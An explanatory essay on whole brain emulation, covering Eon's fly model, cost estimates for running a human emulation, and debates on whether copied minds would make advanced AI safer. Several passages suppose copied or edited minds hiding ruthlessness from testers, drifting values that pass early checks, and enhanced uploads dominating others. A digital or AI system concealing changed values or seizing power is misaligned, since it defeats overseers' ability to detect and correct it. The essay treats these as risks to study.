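Sandberg and Bostrom wrote in their 2008 roadmap that an emulation needs a database of the brain's parts and the rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. It does not need an explanation of why the parts are organised as they are. Suppose neurons firing in rhythm help people combine the colour and shape of an object into one perception. Programmers who had never heard of this could still reproduce it, because the rhythm would appear by itself if the simulated neurons behaved correctly.

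Bostrom included brain emulation as a route to general AI in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The same year, in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, published in The Conversation, he wrote that it would take very sophisticated technology but "no new deep theoretical breakthrough". *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a guide to the book, lists the technologies needed as scanning, software that turns the scans into a model, and computers to run it. All three seemed attainable through steady progress by very roughly mid-century.

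Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy in which emulated people do most of the work. Hanson compares emulation to moving an old program to a new computer. An engineer who writes an emulator for the old machine can run the program without knowing how it works. Hanson and Sandberg, who both advise Eon, each published this argument long before the company made its fly.

In the roadmap, however, Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that nobody could emulate a brain without some understanding of what its parts do, because researchers have to know which data to collect and how to test the result. For example, the 2024 fly model's makers noticed that it was wrong about the neuron Usnea only because biologists already knew that flies need Usnea to start feeding on sugar.

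The argument is weakest on how much detail a copy needs. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, the AI safety researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad, gives the usual reason for thinking that limited detail is enough. People react within a fraction of a second, so each neuron involved must respond even faster. In that time, chemicals can diffuse across the gap at a synapse but not much further. Any other signalling this fast must be electrical, and voltages in brain tissue exist only across cell membranes. A copy would therefore need the membranes and synapses but could leave out most of the cell's other machinery, such as the systems that switch genes on and off.

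Davidad does not think this makes the job easy. Membranes contain many kinds of protein that shape electrical signals, and he put the chance that measuring them would delay a human emulation at about 70%. He put the chance that the brain's glial cells would delay it at about 30%.

His argument also covers only fast thinking. Slower chemical processes have plenty of time to affect learning, and a copy that could not learn a new job would lack much of what makes people generally intelligent.

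### Taking algorithms from brains

Andregg made the second argument when he listed the uses of emulation, which included discovering the "intelligence algorithms that evolution invented in the most expensive training run in history". He was comparing evolution to the training of an AI model, in which a computer repeatedly adjusts the model until it performs well.

Bostrom had described this route in The Conversation too. Researchers already knew that the brain is a neural network, that it learns partly from rewards and that it processes sensory input in layers. If only a few more principles remained to be found, programmers could combine them all into what he called "neuromorphic AI", which borrows from biology without copying it accurately. He expected attempts at emulation to produce this kind of AI before they produced a working emulation. *A case that whole brain emulation research is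 net harmful* accepts this prediction and treats the outcome as a danger.

The past 15 years give less support to this argument. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on the discussion site LessWrong, reviews the main advances in deep learning and estimates how many came from neuroscience. Its generous count is about 20% over the field's whole history, 5% over the past 15 years and almost none over the past five.

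Some famous examples are also weaker than they look. Temporal-difference learning, a method of learning from rewards, resembles the way dopamine neurons behave, but Richard Sutton developed it from psychology and mathematics nearly a decade before the key dopamine finding.

The author then estimated how much $100 million spent on emulation would speed up AI. Neuroscience accounts for perhaps 3% of current AI progress, and $100 million is about 7% of what the world spends each year on the relevant kind of neuroscience:

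```
3% × 7% = 0.21%, or about 0.8 days per year
```

The memo also considers the possibility that AI research will stall until someone finds a missing idea in the brain. If there is a 20% chance per decade of a discovery that saves five years, the 3% becomes 10%, and the gain rises to about two and a half days per year.

These figures are guesses that assume the future will resemble the past, but nobody has had a working copy of a brain to experiment on before. Schons thinks of emulations as scientific instruments for finding nature's solutions to computing problems, and a new instrument can make an old field much more productive. A researcher could run the same emulated animal through the same task a thousand times, changing one connection each time, which is impossible with a living animal.

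AI companies do not act as if brains held many undiscovered algorithms. The memo puts spending on AI research at $100 billion to $200 billion a year, at least 25 times the spending on the relevant neuroscience. The memo argues that if brains were a rich source of ideas, the companies would be making a huge mistake by not moving tens of billions of dollars into studying them. Companies tend to neglect speculative, long-term research, so they may be missing something, but the gap in spending is very large.

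### What an emulated insect would add

A faithful emulation of a fly could not do mathematics or hold a conversation, but it would matter to the first argument as a test of the method. Sandberg and Bostrom listed the assumptions behind emulation, and emulating an insect could test most of them at a small scale.

| Assumption | What a faithful fly emulation would show | What Eon's fly shows |
|---|---|---|
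| A computer can reproduce the brain activity that matters for behaviour | That this is true of one whole brain | That it is true of parts of feeding and grooming |
| Nobody has to understand the whole brain first | That a copy can work before anyone has explained it | Little, because Eon relied on neurons whose roles biologists already knew |
| Some fine detail can be left out | How much can be left out for a fly | That wiring and very simple neurons are enough for some short circuits |
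| Scientists can describe the parts accurately enough | That they can for a fly's neurons, including how they learn | Nothing about learning |
| A computer can run the whole model | Nothing about a model the size of a human brain | Nothing about a model the size of a human brain |

The second row is awkward for Eon, because copying a brain is appealing precisely when nobody has to know what each part does. A model that included the nerve cord and muscles would need fewer hand-picked neurons.

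A comment under *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* suggests another reason to care about small brains, comparing emulation to stealing a technology instead of inventing it. If an advanced civilisation kept its machines in a locked room nearby, people could get better at picking locks for years without getting any machines, then suddenly have them all. Progress in emulation could be similar, because half of a human emulation might do no useful work. Faithful emulations of a series of small animals would give some warning that a human emulation was getting closer.

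Under the second argument, an emulated insect would be most valuable for how it learns. If an emulation could learn to avoid a smell, as living flies do, researchers could trace every change in its connections and work out the rule those changes follow.

Researchers can't find such a rule in Eon's fly, because its connections never change. They could still study how its fixed circuits sort signals, as the 2024 model does with two groups of touch neurons in the antennae, but engineers already know many ways to make a network do this. Schons also includes changes in wiring through experience among the minimum components of a brain emulation. By that standard, Eon's fly lacks a necessary part, and that part is the most relevant to general AI.

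### How emulation compares with current AI

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom thought emulation had one clear advantage over AI because its goal was well defined, whereas AI researchers had no clear way to measure how far they were from success. This has since largely reversed. AI developers now test their systems on hundreds of tasks that people do, while Zanichelli and colleagues list the lack of standard tests as one of the main problems facing emulation.

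AI researchers have generally not been keen on the emulation route. Bostrom and Vincent Müller asked several groups which approaches might contribute most to human-level AI, allowing more than one choice. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, 46% of people at conferences on general AI chose brain emulation, but none of the respondents from a list of the 100 most cited AI authors did.

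That prediction has been right so far. People now write reports and computer programs with AI systems that do not copy a brain, while no emulation has done any useful intellectual work. Schons compares language models to aeroplanes, which fly without copying a bird's feathers or muscles. Engineers may likewise reach general AI without copying a brain.

Forecasters disagree about when that will happen. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gives at least even odds that "Minimal AGI" will arrive by 2028. He uses the term for an AI that can do the kinds of thinking people typically can. The memo forecasts general AI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten. In an older survey, which Bostrom cited in The Conversation in 2014, leading AI researchers saw a 50% chance that by 2050 AI would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person.

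Legg's forecast puts general AI about two decades before even Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation. But if the survey is right, the two could arrive at about the same time, and *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* would overstate the gap by claiming that their timelines have "essentially no overlap".

But the researchers in that survey answered before large language models existed, and AI has improved a great deal since. General AI will therefore probably come from machine learning first. It might then help build the first human emulation, which would still take about a year or more, according to the memo.

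### What one human emulation would cost to run

The same memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, estimates running costs in detail. Its author wrote it with help from the AI model Claude Opus 4.6, which produced most of the appendices, including the one with this estimate. The main steps are simple enough to check by hand.

A human brain has about 170 trillion synapses. A simulation has to store which neurons each synapse joins, how strong it is and how it has recently changed. The central estimate is about 2 million gigabytes in total, or 12 bytes per synapse. The author measures computing in H100s, a widely used AI chip with 80 gigabytes of memory:

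```
170 trillion synapses × 12 bytes ≈ 2 million gigabytes
2 million gigabytes ÷ 80 gigabytes per chip ≈ 25,000 chips
```

The memo rounds this to 20,000 chips, with a range of 10,000 to 40,000. At a rental rate of $2 per chip per hour, one emulation costs about $40,000 an hour. A senior office worker costs about $200 an hour, so at human speed the emulation would cost 200 times as much. At five times human speed, the same amount of thinking would cost 40 times as much as the worker's.

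The chips needed for one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. According to the memo, the world's chip supply will be equivalent to 40 million H100s by the end of 2026, enough for 2,000 emulations if the chips did nothing else. A leading AI model can write a 2,000-word document for a few cents, while an emulation would need several hours at $40,000 an hour.

Andregg expects uploaded people to run faster than real time and keep up with AI, because "transistors are a billion times faster than neurons". But each chip in the memo's estimate would have to simulate 4.3 million neurons, updating them all 10,000 times per second of simulated brain activity. All the chips must finish each update before any can start the next. Each update takes a chip about 11 microseconds (millionths of a second), not counting the time to exchange signals with other chips.

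| Speed of the emulation | Time available for each step |
|---|---|
| Human speed | 100 microseconds |
| 5 times human speed | 20 microseconds |
| 10 times human speed | 10 microseconds |
| 100 times human speed | 1 microsecond |

At five times human speed, the chips have 9 microseconds left in each step to communicate. At ten times, they cannot finish the calculation. Doubling the number of chips would halve each chip's work and might make ten times possible, but it would cost more. At 100 times, each step would last about as long as one message takes to cross the network, so more chips would not help. The limit of about five times therefore depends on cost as well as physics, but a thousandfold speed-up looks out of reach for this kind of simulation.

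### Which assumptions matter most

Some of the memo's assumptions barely affect the price, while others could change it by a factor of ten or more.

| Change to the central estimate | Chips needed | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20,000 | $40,000 |
| Neurons fire three times as often | 20,000 | $40,000 |
| Keep the weakest synapses | 40,000 | $80,000 |
| Store ten times as much about each synapse | 200,000 | $400,000 |
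| Recalculate every synapse at every step | 400,000 to 1,000,000 | $800,000 to $2 million |
| Use chips with 288 gigabytes of memory | 7,000 | Depends on their rental price |

How often the neurons fire makes little difference because the number of chips depends on memory. The chips have calculating power to spare.

The largest reduction in computation comes from skipping inactive synapses. Neurons in the human cortex fire only about one to five times a second, so if a program recalculated every synapse 10,000 times a second, more than 99.9% of those calculations would be unnecessary. The memo assumes a program that updates a synapse only when a signal reaches it. This works on small networks, but nobody has published a test on tens of thousands of chips, where signals would constantly travel between machines.

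The closest real test suggests that the estimate is optimistic. The Fudan team's simulation ran at 1/120th of normal speed, even though it had only about 52 trillion synapses, less than a third of the number in a human brain, and simpler neurons than the memo assumes. Under the memo's estimate, a larger and more detailed simulation would run 120 to 600 times as fast on a similar number of chips. Better chips and software could close part of this large gap.

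The central estimate also assumes that engineers can delete many of the weakest synapses. No one has shown that a detailed brain simulation still works properly after such deletions. They could be especially harmful to learning, since experience might later have strengthened some of the deleted synapses.

Nobody knows how much data an emulation must store about each synapse. If davidad is right that an emulation must record the amounts of many different proteins, 12 bytes will not be enough. A faithful insect emulation could improve the estimate by showing which details researchers can leave out. Eon's fly cannot learn, so it doesn't show how much data an emulation of a learning brain would need to store.

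The cost of running an emulation also depends on the price of chips. The memo uses current prices because it covers a period soon after general AI arrives. If the first human emulation came in the late 2040s, and computing costs halved every three years until then, $40,000 an hour would fall to roughly $300. At five times human speed, an hour's worth of human thinking would cost about $60, less than the office worker costs. But AI models would run on the same cheaper chips, so emulations would still cost much more than AI.

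A generic emulation might also need an education, because combining data from many people would probably scramble what each had learned. An 18-year upbringing at five times human speed would take 3.6 years and cost about $1.3 billion at the memo's price. The emulation's owners would pay this only once, because they could copy the educated version.

### Simpler and distilled copies

The strongest reason to think that less computing power would be enough is that a lot of the brain's biology may be unnecessary for thinking. Joseph Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that about 10¹⁵ calculations a second would probably be enough to match the brain's cognitive work. One H100 chip can do roughly that many in the kind of arithmetic that ordinary AI models use. The memo's central figure for a detailed emulation is about 600 times higher than Carlsmith's.

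Engineers might get closer to Carlsmith's figure by distillation, which means training a small network to imitate a large one. If the small network were the size of a current leading AI model, it would need 8 to 16 chips and cost $16 to $32 an hour. That is more than a thousand times cheaper than the full emulation, and far cheaper than the office worker.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* suggests that this could work for the next few seconds of a person's behaviour but probably would not capture how their beliefs and memories change over years. To teach the small network about those changes, engineers might have to run the full emulation for a long time. Each simulated year would cost about $350 million at human speed, or about $70 million at five times human speed.

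A distilled copy might also no longer be an emulation, because a network trained only to give the same answers need not reproduce what happens inside the brain. It would be closer to the language model trained on someone's diary, though with much better data. Engineers could preserve more of the original by also training the network on the activity inside the emulated brain, but the result would be an ordinary machine-learning system trained on brain data. It would have to outperform systems that learn from text and experiments, which need no brain scan.

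## Whether brain emulation would make advanced AI safer

A human emulation would probably arrive after general AI and cost far more to run, so it would be a poor choice for ordinary intellectual work. Supporters want one anyway because a copied person should already have human values, whereas developers have to train good values into an AI system and cannot be sure that the training worked. AI researchers use the term "alignment" for the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want.

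### The case for copying a person

Andregg argued in his thread that an upload would be "aligned, with your values, memories, relationships, and moral intuitions", and that it would also be editable. Eon Systems went further on a version of its homepage, saying that a digital human is "aligned by definition".

Salamon and Shulman had made a similar case before Eon's announcement, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*. They presented emulation as a possible stage on the way to safe artificial general intelligence (AGI) and asked whether people could arrange for emulation to come first.

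In 2023 davidad proposed a plan that he thought might produce human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding. He discussed it with Anders Sandberg and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* The discussion's organiser said that people usually hope to make AI safer by slowing AI down or by making alignment researchers more productive, and that uploading offers a third option, running uploaded researchers faster. At five times human speed, a team could do ten years of work in two.

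The idea had supporters by May 2024, when the Foresight Institute brought 60 experts to Berkeley for a two-day workshop on whether emulation and other brain technologies could help with AI alignment. Sandberg co-chaired the workshop.

The argument needs four things to be true:

1. A copy of a person's brain keeps that person's values.
2. The copy still has those values after engineers speed it up, duplicate it or edit it.
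3. It arrives early enough to affect how advanced AI turns out.
4. The people who supply the brains, and those who run the copies, are trustworthy.

### Whether a copy would keep its values

If a program must share the original person's values to count as a digital human, then every digital human is aligned with that person "by definition." But a company that scans a brain and runs the result still has to establish whether the program shares those values, which is the hard part.

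Errors in the rules for learning are the main threat. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, the 2026 memo that estimated running costs, contrasts these rules with the way neurons respond from moment to moment. Moment-to-moment thinking seems to tolerate a lot of damage, since patients who lose large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and speak. Learning and emotion are easier to disturb. Common antidepressants alter how people process emotions, and changing one amino acid in an enzyme called COMT measurably affects how people think. Slightly wrong learning rules might therefore change an emulation's personality, and the memo raises the possibility that an uploaded person would be "effectively drunk or insane".

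These examples do not show that values are fragile. Most people who take antidepressants keep their moral views, and their friends still recognise them. But an emulation would probably have many errors at once, and nobody could stop them the way a patient can stop taking a drug that has bad effects. The errors might also push the simulated brain into states that no living brain can reach and that doctors have never seen.

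One participant in the discussion of davidad's plan was more optimistic, arguing that people know roughly how human minds work and what serious problems in them look like, so a flawed copy would probably fail in recognisably human ways. This would apply to a "human-like" system, but less to a "humanish" one, which behaves like a person but works differently inside. The participant thought researchers could tell the two apart by checking whether the copy's responses have the same causes as those in a living brain.

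This check would be useful, but values are hard to test even in people. An employer can find out in an afternoon whether a job applicant knows calculus, but may need years to learn whether the applicant is honest when nobody is watching. A copy whose personality drifts slowly could also pass every test in its first week.

### Copies that cannot learn

Davidad himself wrote in the comments under the discussion that any method he knew of would probably produce uploads unable to learn or form memories. Such an upload would resemble the patient H.M., who could not form new memories after brain surgery.

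Commenters disagreed about how capable an upload would be if it could not learn. One suggested that a copy of an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, made just before the exam, might do about as well as the student, because exam answers often seem to come from knowledge the student already has. Another replied that the student had done most of the learning during months of practice. A copy of the physicist Edward Witten that could not learn would still know a lot of string theory, but it could not write groundbreaking new papers, because each new idea builds on others he worked out earlier.

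Alignment research needs new ideas too. One possible way around the problem is to start many copies of an emulation from the same saved state, and have each work briefly and leave written notes for the next. Davidad thought this might be enough if people can break hard problems into small pieces, but he was very unsure whether they can.

In a later online debate, two people guessed how long each copy would have to last. One gave a better than 20% chance that copies lasting six months could "save the world in 5 years". The other doubted 30 minutes would be enough, thought five or ten hours might be, and expected a month to be enough. These are only guesses, but they suggest that a copy would have to behave like the original for at least hours, and perhaps weeks, which a copy with frozen connections could not do.

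Davidad added that he did not think uploading would save the world even if the copies could learn, and that this was partly why he no longer worked on it.

### Speeding up, copying and editing

Running good researchers faster helps only if they would eventually solve alignment. One commenter on davidad's plan thought today's alignment researchers could probably solve it in a hundred years. Another expected the same researchers to choose a plausible-sounding answer that doesn't work "and kills everyone at the end of the hundred years". Copies running at five times human speed would take 20 years to do a hundred years of work.

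People who share the second commenter's doubts tend to want emulations that are smarter than the originals. Andregg's word "editable" becomes a problem here, because if small chemical changes can alter someone's personality, the much larger changes needed to make a person far more intelligent could alter it more. The memo predicts that the effects of such changes will be harder to work out in a brain than in an AI system whose structure engineers designed. A careful team could make small edits, test each one and keep a copy of the earlier version. But the team would have to notice any damage, and an edited person who had become more ruthless might have good reason to hide it.

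Even perfect copying can also go wrong, because somebody has to choose whom to copy. Suppose a company scans 100 people, then runs 20 copies of each of the five who complain least and work the longest hours. Each of the 100 copies has the values of a real person, but as a group they no longer have the values of the original 100 people. If competing companies do the same, those that select hardest for obedience may win the most business. The owners could also save an emulation's state, ask it to do something it objects to, and restart it from that state with a different request each time it refuses, until one version agrees.

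Salamon and Shulman did not expect a world with emulations to be a "stable resting point", and this kind of pressure helps explain why it might not be. Laws could limit how companies select and copy emulations, but they would have to be in force before the first emulation ran, because afterwards an owner could create a large workforce in the time it takes to copy a file.

### Who would be copied, and who would be in charge

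Known methods of scanning a brain in enough detail destroy it, so the first volunteers would have to die. One commenter on davidad's plan expected few volunteers and thought they would be unusual people, possibly including "a dangerous fanatic". Others replied that astronauts and mountaineers also accept a high risk of death for something they care about, and that people who were already dying might gladly volunteer.

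The replies make it plausible that decent people would come forward. But a good alignment researcher also needs rare skills, so there would be few candidates. And a person who behaves well in ordinary life might not do so as a program that can outthink everyone else and has no body or legal rights. The memo makes a similar point about the extremely unusual circumstances an emulated person would face.

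Even a sane and well-meaning upload would have one person's values, and people disagree about a lot. In the later debate, one commenter warned that enhanced uploads would become far more powerful than everyone else, and that in very unequal societies the powerful have rarely treated the weak well. Andregg would presumably propose uploading many people. That would spread the power more widely, but only if the price fell quickly and the first uploads did not use their head start to keep others out.

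The company in charge might not deserve trust either. The same commenter who worried about fanatics mentioned "MMAcevedo scenarios", after a short story in which people repeatedly copy a man's brain scan and put the copies to work. An emulation is a file, so a thief or a dishonest employee could do this to a person who had agreed only to help with safety research.

The memo's author doubts that a human emulation would be more trustworthy than an AI system. Developers have spent far more effort on testing and aligning language models, and they can see much more of what happens inside them. The second advantage may be smaller than it sounds, because engineers could record every simulated neuron in an emulation, just as they can record every number inside a language model. In both cases, they would still have to work out what the data meant.

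### Arriving after general AI

If general AI comes first, emulated people could not help to make the first such system safe. They might still help with the more powerful systems that follow, but general AI could not produce an emulation immediately. Living neurons take one to three months to mature in a dish before researchers can experiment on them, and more intelligence would not speed this up. Researchers would then have to test the method on a mouse before scanning a person. The memo estimates that all this would take about six months if everything worked the first time, and more realistically over a year, during which AI developers could keep improving their systems.

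A more modest proposal is to study one emulation as a working example of human values and use what researchers learn to build safer AI. This would need fewer emulations, so running costs would matter less, but one person's values might not represent everyone's. According to the memo, there are also easier ways to learn about human values. Researchers can interview people, which, unlike emulating them, would not kill them, and language models have already learned a great deal about morality from human writing. Unlike either of these, an emulation would let researchers trace how a particular value arises in the brain, but it would probably still come too late for the earliest decisions.

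The memo concludes that the safety case for emulation is "weak", and its comments contain little disagreement. One commenter, apparently the LessWrong user Seth Herd, called the memo "correct and important" and agreed that emulation was a bad investment of time or money. The commenter also complained that almost nobody was reading the memo, so we can infer little from the lack of objections.

### If the world paused AI

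The memo's author sees one situation in which emulation might matter. If governments recognise that AI has become too dangerous and agree to halt further development worldwide, researchers would have time to finish an emulation, provided the halt lasts long enough.

The author estimated what $100 million spent now would achieve in that situation. Once general AI exists, it could redo most of today's research quickly, so the money would bring the first emulation forward by only about 0.3 months, or nine days. Those nine days matter only if the moratorium collapses during them. Let *h* be the chance that it collapses in any given month, *T* the number of months needed to build an emulation and Δ the number of months saved:

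```
chance that the time saved matters  ≈  h × Δ × e^(−hT)
highest possible value, at h = 1/T   =  Δ / (e × T)
                                     =  0.3 / (2.718 × 12)  ≈  0.9%
```

The chance of making a difference is highest when the moratorium lasts about as long on average as the emulation takes to build. If the moratorium is very stable, the emulation will be ready in time anyway, and if it is very unstable, it will collapse long before then. The author assumed conditions would be less favorable than the best case and used 0.3%.

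The rest of the estimate consists of guesses. The author put the chance that emulations would be useful for safety at 10%, and the chance of a moratorium in that case at 10%. If both happened, having emulations in time would lower the risk of an existential catastrophe by 10 percentage points:

```
10% × 10% × 0.3% × 10 percentage points  =  0.0003 percentage points
```

That is about one chance in 330,000 of preventing a catastrophe. Smaller sums would achieve more per dollar, because the first grants would pay for the most useful work. According to the memo, a $10 million programme might be worth funding, but a $1 billion programme would be far from worth it.

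Raising both 10% guesses to 50% would make the result 25 times as high. The result depends just as much on the nine days, which in turn depend on how much of today's work a future AI would make obsolete. The estimate is therefore more useful for seeing what a supporter of emulation would have to believe than for finding the true value.

Another difficulty with this scenario is that a moratorium that allowed emulation research might allow the AGI research it was meant to stop. In the later debate, one commenter argued that governments should fund emulation once they had banned AGI research. Another answered that research into human emulation is AGI research, because it aims to put human intelligence into a computer.

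### How partial emulations could speed up AI

That second commenter had written an essay, published on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, arguing that emulation research is harmful by default because of the years of unfinished work that would come before a complete human emulation. The commenter would welcome a finished emulation and thinks it could help protect people from dangerous AI.

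Some parts of the brain are much easier to copy than others, so researchers will produce partial brain emulations long before a whole one. A partial emulation could be as small as an accurate long-term model of a single neuron. If it captures something that makes people intelligent, AI companies could add it to their systems. They are better than brain researchers at turning such discoveries into products. The essay suggests that solving 5% to 95% of the problem would do harm, and only a nearly complete solution would do good.

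The author compares this with the history of AI safety research. Researchers who tried to make future AI safe had to study how intelligence works. The author thinks the ideas they published helped others build more powerful AI while alignment remained unsolved.

AI companies would only need a partial emulation to be useful, not safe or humane. They could correct its flaws with further training, whereas an emulation team would have to reproduce nearly everything that makes a person decent. The author therefore expects the dangerous uses to come first.

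The essay considers several ways to avoid the problem:

- **Work in secret until the emulation is finished.** The author doubts that a project this large could go many years without a leak.
- **Copy the brain without trying to understand it.** A team would still have to test small pieces along the way, and anyone who learned its methods could copy those pieces too.
- **Leave out learning.** The result would be safer to publish, but the author thinks a person who lasts a minute would be about as useful as existing language models.

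Researchers may also be tempted to fill gaps with machine learning, by training an artificial network to do the job of a brain part whose workings they cannot measure. The neurons in the visual model of Eon's fly get their properties from training, so they may not match a real fly's. This may not matter for a fly's eyesight, but a human emulation built this way could act like the original for 30 seconds and then gradually diverge, because it learns in a way that no human does. The more gaps a team fills this way, the less reason anyone has to assume that the emulation shares human values.

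Thiergart had a similar concern in the discussion of davidad's plan, when the organiser suggested skipping the scan and training a large AI model to predict brain activity. She was deeply interested in whether this would work, but worried that it might produce a powerful system that was not necessarily aligned.

The main weakness in the essay's argument is that AI has borrowed little from neuroscience in recent years. The author accepts this and explains that neuroscience is not yet advanced enough to offer much. That may be right, but it means the lack of borrowing so far cannot count against the argument. Flourish, a company that has raised $500 million according to the essay, provides better evidence. One of its neuroscientists wants to collect brain data "to support the discovery of the core algorithm". Some investors evidently think brains still contain ideas worth taking, though $500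 million is less than 1% of what the world spends on AI research each year.

### Byrnes's case for connectomes

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that mapping brains could make AI safer. He also wrote the sceptical piece about copying a brain without reverse-engineering it, and he agrees with the essay that a project to emulate a whole human would probably do harm. But he thinks mapping connectomes is different, because the parts of the brain that would help AI developers most are not the parts that would help with alignment.

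He thinks the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, runs a fairly uniform learning system. Anyone who worked out how it learns could build powerful AI. But neuroscientists have already published tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex, and a wiring map would add little because it shows a brain at a single moment, not how it changes.

A deeper part of the brain, which Byrnes calls the "Steering Subsystem", contains the basis of innate drives such as hunger, loneliness and compassion. It consists of a few thousand small groups of neurons, each with its own function. Researchers carefully describe about ten of these groups a year, so if there are 3,000, describing them all will take about 300 years. A connectome would show which groups connect to which, and so which ones to study first.

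Knowing how the brain produces compassion might help developers design an AI system with something similar. Byrnes expects this knowledge to be of little use to anyone who only wants to make AI more capable. Developers can build a system that pursues goals effectively without deciding which goals are good, and he complains that most of them ignore that question.

The essay replied that many people have promised a lot of safety in exchange for a little extra speed, with bad results. It also suggested that research safe enough to publish would probably not reach the hardest parts of alignment. Publishing a mouse's connectome would also help others build partial emulations, perhaps with a cortex many times larger than a mouse's.

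Byrnes is more convincing on one point, because he says which part of the brain carries which risk, so others can check his reasoning. The essay treats emulation research mostly as a single activity. But even on Byrnes's account, the benefit is a long way off. He hopes for a basic human connectome in about 2040, or 2050 or later if money is short, and researchers would then need years to interpret it. He also thinks there is a substantial chance that superintelligent AI will come within 20 years.

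Byrnes's position also gives little support to Eon's approach. He thinks emulating a brain without understanding it is impractical, and compares it to simulating a computer chip one transistor at a time. He says the fastest modern computer could not run the 1972 video game *Pong* at normal speed that way.

### A day sooner for AI, nine days sooner for emulation

By the memo's rough estimates, spending $100 million on the research would bring the first emulation forward by nine days and general AI forward by about a day. If both figures are right, the research does little good by speeding up emulation and little harm by speeding up general AI.

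The essay's author would probably reject the comparison, because the memo's figure is based on how much AI has gained from neuroscience on average. A project that came close to success would be far from average. Suppose there were a 1% chance that it gave AI companies a discovery worth five years of progress:

```
1% × 5 years  =  0.05 years, or about 18 days
```

That possibility alone would outweigh the nine days gained. But a $100 million project is unlikely to come that close to a human emulation, which is expected to cost at least a hundred times as much. The essay is therefore more convincing about a huge, successful programme than about the grants people are likely to make soon.

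### What a working insect emulation would test

Only some of the safety argument's premises can be tested on an insect. One is that a copy preserves what makes an individual different from others of its kind. If copied flies avoided the smells that the originals had learned to avoid, the copying would have preserved one simple habit. A human copy would face a much harder test, because people acquire many of their values through experience.

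A fly that could keep learning would also help show how much small errors matter. Researchers could make its learning rules wrong on purpose, by 1% in one copy and 10% in another, and run both for several simulated weeks. If the copies stayed close to living flies, the memo's comparison with drugs would look less worrying. If a 1% error soon produced strange behaviour, nobody should trust a human emulation without far better measurements. Researchers could run similar tests after adding neurons or speeding up the simulation.

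Emulating an insect would be a relatively safe way to test for the hazard the essay describes. Flies have no cortex, so an emulated fly would be less useful to AI companies than an emulated mouse. If the companies adopted the fly's learning rules anyway, that would be a warning against emulating more complex brains. But they might ignore the fly and still be interested in a mouse.

Emulating a fly could not show that human values survive copying. A fly that avoids a smell has a preference, but it makes no promises and has no reason to hide what it wants. Researchers can check that preference in a few minutes, but they may not learn whether a person is honest until that person would benefit from lying. Emulating a fly also could not show whether a company would treat emulated people fairly, or whether the first human emulation would be ready in time to make advanced AI safer.
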